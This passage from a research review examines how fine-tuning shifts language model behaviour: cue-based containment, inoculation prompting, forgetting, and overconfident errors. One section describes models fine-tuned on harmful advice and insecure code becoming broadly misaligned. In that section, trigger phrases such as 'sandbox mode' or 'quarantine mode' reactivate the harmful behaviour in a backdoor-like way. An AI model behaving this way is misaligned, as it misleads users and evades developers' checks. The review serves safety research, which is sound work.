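These tests used greedy decoding, which can hide smaller differences. On Question/Answer prompts, Qwen2.5 1.5B failed to reply with just a letter 99.9% of the time after standard training and 99.5% of the time after training in the other layout. The labels had a clearer effect on the combined probability of the four letters as the first token, which fell from 0.95 before training to 0.20 after standard training and 0.32 after training in the other layout.

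Ren and colleagues also trained chat models on GSM8K, and the labels sometimes gave very little protection. Before the maths training, Llama 3.2 3B followed the letter instruction 97% of the time in its better layout. This fell to 40% after training in that layout and to 45% after training in the other. Chat models have already seen many layouts in earlier training, which the researchers could not control.

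To explain why labels matter at all, they split the influence formula from the first section into two parts. If $u$ is a token in the training data and $o$ is a token whose log-probability one wants to track, then a training step on $u$ changes it by roughly

$$\Delta(o,u) \approx \eta\,(g_o^\top g_u)(h_{L,o}^\top h_{L,u}) + \eta\,(W^\top g_o)^\top (W^\top g_u)\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} h_{\ell,o}^\top h_{\ell,u}$$

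Here $g$ is the target minus the model's prediction, $h_\ell$ is the activation in layer $\ell$, and $W$ is the matrix that converts the last activation into logits. The full formula also has a term for words that the two contexts share. The first part is large when training on either token pushes the same words up or down. The second part can connect different words and depends on how similarly the model processes the two contexts in each layer.

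Ren and colleagues then changed only the labels on maths problems. The first part shrank mainly because the pushes matched less well, and the second because the activations became less similar. The formula is approximate, and it often gives the wrong direction for an influence in roughly the first hundred training steps.

### Training on lists and poems

Many cues in real data give more indication of how to answer than labels like "Problem:". In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) used prompts that name the style of answer the user wants. They took 1,000 requests from Alpaca, had GPT-4o reduce each to its core, and added a request for a list or a poem, as in "Write a poem to explain the role of analytics in marketing". GPT-4o also wrote the example answers. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different styles and tested each copy on general requests in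 every style. They scored each copy by how often a judge preferred its answer to GPT-4o's, with a correction for length.

Training on one style improved the answers to prompts that asked for that style and generally made the model worse at following instructions on other prompts. Whether the style request came at the beginning or the end of the prompt made little difference. Mixing in requests without a style reduced the benefit. In later runs with 10,000 examples per style, the same Llama model's score on matching prompts rose by between 2.0 points (for code) and 19.7 points (for legal documents). Training on a style also made the model less safe, mostly on requests in the same style.

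The lower scores elsewhere show that some effect of the training spread, but they don't show that the style spread, because a judge will mark an answer down for being vague or wrong as well as for containing an unwanted list. To find out whether the style spread, Xiao and colleagues would have had to count the lists and poems in answers to prompts that asked for neither.

### Inoculation prompting

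If a cue can confine a behaviour, a developer can add one on purpose. In inoculation prompting, the cue is a request for the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a company has thousands of replies to customers that are helpful but sarcastic. The developer adds "You are sarcastic" to every training prompt, fine-tunes the model, and leaves the sentence out when customers use it. The developer hopes the model will then be helpful without being sarcastic.

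The gradient formula gives one reason to expect this. Suppose the original model would begin with a sarcastic phrase 2% of the time, or 70% if asked to be sarcastic. With the request, the push on that phrase falls from 0.98 to 0.30, so training changes the weights less. The request doesn't make the helpful content any more probable, so the model still has to learn it.

The persona view gives another explanation. If the user has asked for insecure code, a careful Assistant might write it as readily as a malicious one, so the example no longer makes a malicious persona more likely.

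Both arguments depend on what the request means. The objection to inoculation prompting is that the meaning may matter less than it seems, because any sentence that appears in every training prompt can also work as a tag. The model might then associate everything it learns from the data, wanted and unwanted, with that sentence. A test without the sentence would find less of the unwanted behaviour, and the developer would wrongly attribute this to the meaning of the request.

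In February 2026, two researchers looked for this effect by repeating and extending seven inoculation experiments. They compared the usual requests with irrelevant sentences, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise". They also reworded the request, in most cases thousands of times, so that no fixed wording could serve as a tag.

In one experiment, about 10,000 examples taught a Qwen2.5 model to answer playfully and in French. Adding a fixed request for playfulness to the training prompts suppressed both behaviours, even though the request never mentioned French. Varying the wording of the request restored most of the French but increased the playfulness only slightly. Irrelevant sentences also suppressed at least one learned behaviour in most of the experiments. When the training data was insecure code, training under Qwen's default system prompt and testing under "You are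 a helpful assistant" was enough to reduce emergent misalignment considerably.

The objection does not fit every result. When the training data was maths in Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant sentences made both habits spread further to ordinary chat. Rewording also usually brought back more of the unwanted behaviour, but this is hard to interpret because rewording may weaken the inoculation itself as well as the tag. Some of the requests described the training answers so completely that the model had almost nothing left to learn, which suppresses good and bad habits alike. The researchers concluded that the tag effect accounts for part of the apparent benefit, but could not say how much. Most of their results come from a single training run per condition.

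### An invented word for a harmful mode

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried replacing the ordinary request with a new token, which they added to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super 120B, an Nvidia base model. Ordinary prompts never contain such a token, and a developer can stop the model from producing it. But a new token means nothing to a model, and Tan and others (2025) had found that irrelevant prompts don't inoculate, so the researchers had to give the token a meaning before using it.

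1. They trained the base model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents, mixed with as much ordinary pretraining text. In the documents, AI systems behave harmfully in a special mode named by the new token and normally outside it. A stage like this, between pretraining and chat training, is called midtraining.
2. They taught the model to chat with 200,000 conversations that never mention the token.
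3. They fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations with harmful advice about money, health and extreme sports, under system prompts that placed it in the special mode. Four more versions of this data gave the same advice in German, in capital letters, in Shakespearean English or in verse.
4. They tested the model without the token, on new questions about the same subjects and on six broader tests of misalignment.

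In the four rewritten versions, the style and the harmful advice appear in the same answers to the same prompts. If the token works only as a tag, it should confine both to the special mode. If its meaning matters, the harmful advice should stay in that mode while the German spreads beyond it.

The results mostly support the second prediction. All four styles spread to the test questions to some degree. German and Shakespearean English spread about as much as with ordinary inoculation prompting, while capitals and verse spread less. The table gives the rates of harmful behaviour, averaged over the five versions of the data.

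| Training | System prompt in the test | Harmful advice (%) | Misalignment on broader tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same system prompts, no midtraining | Ordinary | 49 | 41 |
| With midtraining | Ordinary | 21 | 17 |
| With midtraining | "sandbox mode" | 38 | 27 |
| With midtraining | "simulation mode" | 43 | 33 |
| With midtraining | "quarantine mode" | 51 | 37 |

The model in the first row was fine-tuned with the same system prompts, but for that model the token's name was a string of existing tokens with no special meaning. These prompts did not reduce the harmful behaviour compared with using no system prompt, which is evidence against the tag effect. However, the researchers varied the wording, which may have weakened any such effect.

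Further controls suggest that the documents' meaning explains only some of the benefit. O'Brien and colleagues made three more sets of documents in which the special mode has nothing to do with harm. In one, the AI relates everything to baking; in another, to the Golden Gate Bridge; in the third, the mode changes nothing. Models trained on these still gave harmful advice less often than the baseline, by 9 percentage points on average, and scored 13 points lower on the broader tests. The documents about harmful modes reduced these measures by 31.5 and 20 points respectively, so the unrelated documents had about two thirds of the effect on the broader tests.

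The last three rows of the table show results for the third set of prompts from the test above. None contains the new token, yet all three brought harmful behaviour back. With "quarantine", the English word closest to the token's name, the model gave harmful advice as often as the model without midtraining. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the same prompts had produced no harmful advice and only 2% misalignment on the broader tests, so the words alone don't cause the behaviour. All three prompts also copy the form of some training prompts, which put the assistant "in" a certain mode, so the whole sentence may be part of the cue.

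A related experiment used reinforcement learning to reward models for giving harmful advice and following formatting instructions at the same time. When the researchers added new formatting instructions to the test questions, the midtrained models became more misaligned again, because such instructions had become an unintended cue for misalignment.

The method is also hard to get right. It was not consistently effective on a 30-billion-parameter model, and on a 550-billion-parameter model it reduced only the broader misalignment. Increasing the documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made the results worse. Compared with this method, ordinary inoculation prompting, with 64 rewordings of a plain request for harmful advice, led to harmful advice less often, similar broader misalignment and better transfer of the styles. The model probably already knew all four styles from pretraining,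 so the experiment doesn't show whether a newly learned skill would transfer as easily.

### What decides between spread and containment

A cue seems to contain a behaviour best when the model has learned to do something else without the cue. In the two-mode test, half of the examples showed the student's own way of answering under the other tag. Ren's base models already consistently gave letters in the layout that stayed intact, and the synthetic documents described normal behaviour outside the special mode. The model that produced the goblins apparently learned no such alternative, since a reward that applies only under one prompt doesn't discourage them under others.

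The meaning of the cue affects which behaviours stay confined to it. A request for harmful advice explains why an answer is harmful but not why it is in German, and the German spread more easily than the harm did. The persona view predicts this difference, which is hard to explain if the model treats the prompt as an arbitrary tag. But neither view fits all the results, because harmless documents about baking also reduced the harm.

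Whether a learned behaviour appears also depends on how similar a new prompt is to the training context. The word "sandbox" partly triggered a behaviour that the model had learned under a different word, so a cue is better understood as a range of similar prompts than as one exact word.

The results conflict most on the effect of irrelevant sentences. Tan and others found that these don't inoculate, and the system prompts in O'Brien's control did not confine the harm either. But in most of the February experiments, irrelevant sentences suppressed some of what the model had learned, and in the Spanish one they had the opposite effect. The conflict could come from differences in the models, the data, or how much each study varied the wording of its prompts.

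## When fine-tuning turns right answers into wrong ones

A right-to-wrong flip is a question that a model answers correctly before fine-tuning and incorrectly after it. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 test questions correctly, and fine-tuning corrects 80 of its errors but causes 60 right-to-wrong flips. Its score rises to 720, even though it now misses 8.6% of the questions it used to answer correctly. A developer who looks only at the score will not see this loss.

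The 80 new right answers don't make up for the 60 lost ones if different people need them. It also matters whether the model can still produce the old answers under some conditions or has lost them entirely.

### Counting the flips

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 models with the versions they started from. They gave both versions of each model the same multiple-choice questions from 12 public benchmarks and counted the flips. Their basic measure of forgetting, $F$, is the number of right-to-wrong flips divided by the number of questions. In the example, $F$ is 6%.

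Some of these flips are only luck. A model may guess correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards without having forgotten anything. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. With accuracy $a$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of questions it gets right by luck is then $(1-a)/(k-1)$, and the corrected measure is

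$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a^{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

The model in the example gets 30% of the questions wrong before training. With four options per question, it must have guessed another 10% correctly. Multiplying that 10% by the 28% it gets wrong after training gives 2.8%, which leaves 3.2% as forgetting.

This correction may well be too small. It gives a lucky guess the same chance of being right again as any other correct answer, but a model that still doesn't know the answer will guess wrong three times out of four. If a model knows the same 60% of the answers before and after training and makes fresh guesses on the rest, 7.5% of all questions (40% × ¼ × ¾) would flip from right to wrong by luck alone, which is more than the 6% in the example. The true number is probably lower because real models often repeat the same guess, but Harmon and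 colleagues sampled the answers at temperature 0.6, which adds flips. A developer can measure the effect of chance by running the unchanged model twice and counting the flips.

Their results by training stage are as follows.

| Training | Right-to-wrong flips | Wrong-to-right flips |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or maths | Low to moderate, higher for maths models | Few |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Low to moderate, highest in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in maths |
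| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, but moderate in general knowledge and high in culture | Many, mainly in maths and logic |
| Reasoning training of a chat model on little data | Few | Few |
| Reasoning training of a chat model on much data | Varies | Varies |

Larger models usually forgot less. Harmon and colleagues found much less forgetting than many earlier studies had, and they attributed this to research on forgetting often using set-ups that differ from how developers train models. However, the reasoning models had gone through SFT, reinforcement learning or both, and the results don't separate the effects of the two methods.

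Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found that some of the flips were caused by the format of the answer. When the options were numbers, models trained on code reasoning gave the number instead of the option's letter. Others put the answer inside a Python program. Whether such an answer counts as forgotten depends on the software that extracts it. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that a model may stop giving an answer without having lost the underlying knowledge.

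### The case for real loss

Training a model on facts it doesn't know can damage its recall of facts it already knows. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, showed this by fine-tuning five Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on short factual questions about places. Before fine-tuning, they had each model complete sentences about every fact many times, then sorted the facts into five groups, from those the model never completed correctly to those it got right more than 75% of the time.

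Accuracy peaked at 240 training examples, whichever group the examples came from. Llama 3 8B scored 8.86 percentage points lower after training on 1,920 unknown facts than after training on 240. The paper's headline figure of up to 14% compares the model trained on 1,920 unknown facts with one trained on 240 partly known facts, so it reflects a difference in both the amount and the type of data.

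The table shows how Llama 3 8B did after 1,920 examples, on test questions about the same topics.

| Facts in the training data | Accuracy on partly known facts (%) | Accuracy on well-known facts (%) | Average over all five groups (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 55.03 | 83.46 | 45.47 |
| Partly known (right 25–50% of the time) | 75.61 | 90.71 | 57.53 |
| Well known | 68.28 | 93.19 | 53.93 |

All three models learned the same format from the same number of examples, so the format cannot explain why training on unknown facts led to more errors. Larger training steps may explain it. A model gives a low probability to the correct answer when a fact is unknown, and the gradient formula from the first section shows that a lower probability produces a larger step. Ye and colleagues found that the model trained on unknown facts also had first-token probabilities furthest from the original model's.

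Ye and colleagues then undid part of the training by resetting the weights that had changed most to their original values. In Llama 3 8B, resetting 20% of the weights removed more than 90% of the total change. This raised accuracy on the trained topics for every model that had seen 1,920 examples. The model trained on unknown facts improved from 44.96% to 54.81%. Accuracy on the training questions improved as well. They conclude that up to 90% of the updates added no knowledge.

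The experiment shows that much of the training was harmful or useless, but it doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model had lost the facts. Resetting a weight copies information back from the original model, so the facts would return whether training had erased them or only hidden them. Training on unknown answers may also train a model to guess, and it might then guess even on questions it could answer correctly.

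Another result of the experiment suggests that these scores depend heavily on format. Resetting 60% of the weights removed about 99% of the change, which made the model nearly identical to the original. Its accuracy on the trained topics was below 2%, although the original had completed many of these facts correctly. It probably no longer gave short answers in the expected form. If so, a small part of the fine-tuning taught the format that made the knowledge measurable, and much of the rest did damage.

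The damage was also concentrated in the topics the model was trained on. In these runs, increasing the number of unknown facts from 240 to 1,920 lowered accuracy by about 10 points on those topics, but by only 3 points on 14 other topics.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's skills. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, used a card game in which a model must combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. ("OOD" stands for out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data.) Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in one of the tests.

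A Llama model with 11 billion parameters had learned the format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the changed rules kept rising until about checkpoint 140, then fell while its accuracy under the training rules kept improving. Learning the format cannot have caused a fall that began so much later. The model may instead still be counting kings as 10, as it did throughout training, in which case it can still do the arithmetic but is applying the wrong rule.

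Reinforcement learning restored part of the lost performance if it started neither too early nor too late in SFT, but performance rarely exceeded its early peak. Jin and colleagues point out that a hand of cards often has several valid equations. SFT penalizes every equation except the one in the example, whereas with a reward for correct results, any valid equation earns credit.

They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on worked reasoning examples, followed by reinforcement learning on maths, and tested it on six benchmarks outside mathematics.

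| Benchmark | Best checkpoint during SFT | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.37 | 52.13 | 52.31 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 66.96 | 59.50 | 65.20 |
| Safety | 74.50 | 70.10 | 72.90 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 67.14 | 65.71 | 71.43 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.93 | 32.80 | 33.92 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 27.65 | 26.42 | 32.10 |
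| Average | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |

SFT lowered the average score and reinforcement learning raised it again, but largely through gains on different benchmarks from the ones that had fallen most. About 85% of the decline came from IFEval, TruthfulQA and safety, while the three exam-style benchmarks lost little more than a point each. After reinforcement learning, the average recovered largely because MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA rose well above their earlier values, while the model's ability to follow instructions hardly improved.

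The loss also looks larger because Jin and colleagues measured it from the checkpoint that happened to do best on these benchmarks, rather than from the model before SFT. The table therefore shows that training too long lowered performance, but not that SFT left the model worse than before.

### Smaller steps and reweighted tokens

Lin and colleagues reduced the loss of general ability by using a smaller learning rate, and their models still did about as well on the target domain. This supports their argument that SFT doesn't have to cause so much forgetting. But Ye and colleagues saw forgetting at a learning rate of 0.00001, the same as the peak rate in OLMo 2's SFT, so the problem isn't limited to careless developers.

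Lin and colleagues also concede that a small learning rate is not always enough. They propose Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), which changes how much each token of an example answer counts in training. In general, a reweighted loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Ordinary SFT gives every token the weight $w_t = 1$. Lowering a token's weight trains the model less strongly to predict that token, and a weight of zero removes the token from the loss.

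Two other methods give an idea of which tokens do the harm. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) targets tokens where the model is confident but the example answer differs, such as when a training answer gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and the model is nearly certain of Canberra. It measures confidence by entropy, which is low when one or a few tokens hold most of the probability. Leaving out the tokens in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability reduced the loss of general ability. The full method instead gives each token less weight the lower its entropy, with no cutoff.

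*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports a similar benefit from leaving out tokens to which the model assigns low probability, whether or not it assigns high probability to a different token. Training on answers written by a language model also did less damage to other tasks than training on the reference answers, apparently because they contain fewer improbable tokens. This result fits the gradient formula but is harder to reconcile with the off-model data study, in which the improbability of the text explained little of the damage.

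These methods also make it harder to replace outdated answers. If a company fine-tunes a model to use a product's new name, the model confidently predicts the old name where the training data has the new one. Reducing the weight of that token makes the model more likely to keep using the old name.

TALR balanced new and old abilities better than would be expected from a small learning rate combined with any of the alternatives Lin and colleagues tried, which included LoRA, an L2 penalty on the weights, and averaging the weights of different models. No method they tested removed the trade-off completely. Harmon and colleagues also tried averaging, with little success. For two of the three models they tested, mixing in even a small share of the original weights made performance worse.

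### Telling lost knowledge from hidden knowledge

A smaller learning rate can prevent flips, but it doesn't reveal what happened to the answers in a model that has already changed. To find out, one has to try to get them back without giving them away. Several tests do this:

- **Accept the answer in another form.** A reader can look for the right answer inside a program or a long sentence, or compare the model's probabilities for the possible answers without letting it write anything.
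- **Change the prompt.** A few solved examples, the layout from an earlier stage of training or an explicit instruction may be enough to switch the new habit off.
- **Start the answer.** If a few neutral words in the model's old style lead to the right answer, the new opening was the problem.
- **Train briefly on something unrelated.** In the off-model data study, a model's own chat answers restored much of its lost mathematics.
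- **Look inside.** A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can test whether they still distinguish the right answer from wrong ones.

If a prompt recovers an answer that the model could hardly have guessed, fine-tuning had not erased that answer. Failing to recover an answer is much weaker evidence that it was erased, because an untried prompt might have worked. The model that answered "True" to everything did no better when its prompt included four solved trivia questions, so the right answers may have been erased or may still have been recoverable with a different prompt.

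A fine-tuned model can also appear to recover a right answer by luck. Given enough attempts, it will get any multiple-choice question right, so extra samples are informative only for open-ended questions or when compared with samples from a model that never knew the answer. Probes can mislead too, because they may find information in the activations that the model never uses when it answers.

There are some clear cases of hidden skill so far, such as the mathematics in the off-model data study. Harmon and colleagues also cite Kotha and others, who concluded in a 2024 study that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt and does not erase its abilities. There is less evidence of this kind for facts. Ye and colleagues have the best evidence that facts are lost, but they didn't try to recover the missing facts without using the original weights.

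### How a changed pattern becomes an error

Fine-tuning can teach a model a response format that rules out the right answer, even if the model could otherwise give it. For example, the model might reply "True" to a trivia question. More often, the format allows an answer but not the reasoning needed to reach it, as when Tülu 3 replied to logic questions with a single word.

A model can reflexively start an answer with "No" even when it could have answered correctly. It may then contradict the "No", as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with 5+8=13, or invent a reason for it. Inventing a reason is worse for users because nothing in the answer then shows that the model could have got it right.

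Fine-tuning can also make a model end its answers too soon. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model, on data from the game show Family Feud, in which 100 people answer questions such as what people read besides books. The model was trained to give each answer as often as the respondents had. These answers were only a few tokens long, and the model also learned to produce a special token that ends the answer.

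Afterwards, Jo asked the model eight unrelated questions, 100 times each. About a third of its short stories broke off early. Its jokes were more varied than before, but they consistently stopped after the setup, for example "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" It was also less friendly when asked how it was.

A small rise in the probability of stopping could be enough to cause this. If a story has 20 sentences and the model has a 2% chance of stopping after each one, it will break off early in $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%, of cases. (These figures are illustrative, since Jo did not report the probability of the end token.) The model still finished most of its stories, so it clearly had the ability to do so. Blocking the end token for the first few hundred tokens would show whether the model finishes the story when it can't stop early.

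Jo compared the model trained on Family Feud with the same model trained on opinion polls, where every answer is a single letter. The poll-trained model's stories and jokes did not noticeably change, but its accuracy fell on almost all of the 15 MMLU subjects Jo shows, while the Family Feud model's accuracy improved. Jo suspects that training on single-letter answers interfered with how the model handles letters in other tasks.

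A model trained on poll data learns to spread its probability over several options, because respondents disagree. That would explain why the model became less certain, but not why it became less accurate. Jo counted the most probable letter as the answer, and spreading probability more evenly doesn't by itself change which letter is most probable. Jo calls the explanations for both results inconclusive, and the study covers only one very small model.

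### Confident errors

Fine-tuning can also make an existing error harder to notice. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. They defined a model's confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, and counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%. The base models each gave 38 to 104 such answers, and the chat versions 560 to 2,061. This measure of confidence doesn't always match how assertive an answer sounds.

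The chat versions had gone through several kinds of training, so this rise is not the effect of SFT alone. Huang and colleagues tested the published checkpoints of Tülu 3 to separate the effects of the training stages. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Stage | Confident and right (% of questions) | Confident and wrong (% of questions) | Wrong among confident answers (%) |
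|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49 | 0.28 | 4 |
| After SFT | 13.25 | 1.16 | 8 |
| After preference training | 21.29 | 2.79 | 12 |
| After reinforcement learning | 24.62 | 3.83 | 13 |

SFT raised the number of confident errors from 63 to 258, and the later stages raised it to 852, so SFT accounts for about a quarter of the total increase. The model also became more confident when it was right, so a simple count of errors exaggerates the problem. But the share of errors among confident answers doubled with SFT, so high confidence became a less reliable sign that an answer was right.

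The measure depends on how answers are formatted. In another series of checkpoints, based on Mistral 7B, SFT seemed to reduce confident errors from 186 to 13. But the fine-tuned model answered in full sentences, and the less predictable words around the answer lowered the average probability. Huang and colleagues report that with a threshold of 80%, the fine-tuned model made more confident errors than the base model.

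Huang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the trained weights from that of the chat format by giving chat models a plain prompt with only a question and "A:". Mistral 7B made 864 confident errors with the plain prompt and 1,630 in the chat format, compared with 63 for the base model. Llama 3 8B made 108 with the plain prompt and 637 in the chat format, compared with 18 for its base model. They conclude that the weights account for most of the increase, but for Llama most of the increase disappeared without the chat format. Training is still responsible, because a chat format has no special effect until training gives it one. But much of the overconfidence may be tied to that context, like the habits in the previous section.

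It is unclear how many of these confident errors replaced correct answers. The chat models are less accurate than their base versions in the main results, but more accurate in the results for the separate datasets. Some of the errors may be on questions that the base model also got wrong, but with less confidence.

For most of the confident errors, the model does not seem to encode the right answer. The first token of the correct answer was the model's top choice in 3.8% of the cases, and in more than a third it was not among the top 50. Probes of the model's activations did not find the correct answer either. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each of these questions, 68.4% of the errors came back unchanged, so asking again is not a reliable check.

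A plausible reason SFT contributes to the effect is that the answers in its training examples usually express no doubt. A model can learn to answer firmly from these examples more easily than it can learn all the facts. Prompting the model to admit uncertainty worked badly. In Llama 3 8B, the prompt removed 5.6% of the confident errors, but the model kept only 65.2% of its correct answers.

### Wrong answers in the training data

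The training examples discussed so far have mostly been correct. If they contain errors, a model may start giving wrong answers to questions it used to get right simply because it learned those errors. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. The errors were obvious in some versions of the data and subtle in others. An LLM judge graded the models' answers to 100 synthetic questions in each field.

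In finance, health and law, performance rose steeply as the share of correct data went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. In coding it improved more gradually. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that at least half of the data has to be correct for a model to do reliably well. When most of the data was wrong, obvious errors hurt performance more than subtle ones. Subtle errors led to more misaligned answers in finance and law. This may be because bad advice that looks competent suggests an author who means to deceive, as the persona view would predict.

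The paper is inconsistent about the effect of smaller amounts of bad data. The abstract says that 10 to 25% incorrect data "dramatically" lowers performance, while the results section calls the effects of the same amounts insignificant. The experiment can't show how much harm the incorrect data did, because no model was fine-tuned on entirely correct data for comparison. The point for 100% correct data in the graphs is the original GPT-4o without fine-tuning, which scored between 96% and 100%. A model trained on 90% correct data might score lower than that because of the incorrect 10%, or because fine-tuning itself did some harm.

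The threshold may also depend on Ouyang and colleagues' use of greedy decoding. If the model has learned roughly how often each answer occurs in the data, greedy decoding will produce a short right answer as long as no single wrong answer is more common. Errors usually differ from one another, so the model could answer correctly even when most of the data is wrong, which might explain the steep rise at 25%. At a normal temperature, the same models might give wrong answers much more often.

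### When a shift does no harm

A new pattern can be very common without causing errors, depending partly on where it appears in the response. Tülu 3's "I hope it is correct" comes after the solution and cannot change it, but a needless "No" at the beginning can. A different tone is also usually safe if the model still works through the problem as usual, as the student models trained on pirate speech apparently did.

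A habit that is harmless on one task can badly harm the model's output on another. Very short answers did not hurt Jo's model on multiple-choice questions, but they ruined its jokes. Developers therefore have to test tasks that need a long answer, a different format or several steps of reasoning, even if the fine-tuned model will mostly do simpler tasks. It also helps if users can override the habit and get a complete story when they ask for one.

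Most of the training examples should cover things the model at least partly knows. The dataset should be no larger, and the learning rate no higher, than the task requires. Greater confidence does little harm where people check every answer, but it is dangerous where software passes on confident answers without review and sends only the doubtful ones to a person.

To check for harm, a developer can take questions that the original model answers correctly in nearly every sample and count how many the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Comparing two runs of the original model gives the number of errors to expect by chance. If the fine-tuned model makes no more errors than that on a large and varied set of questions, fine-tuning has probably changed only how the answers look.
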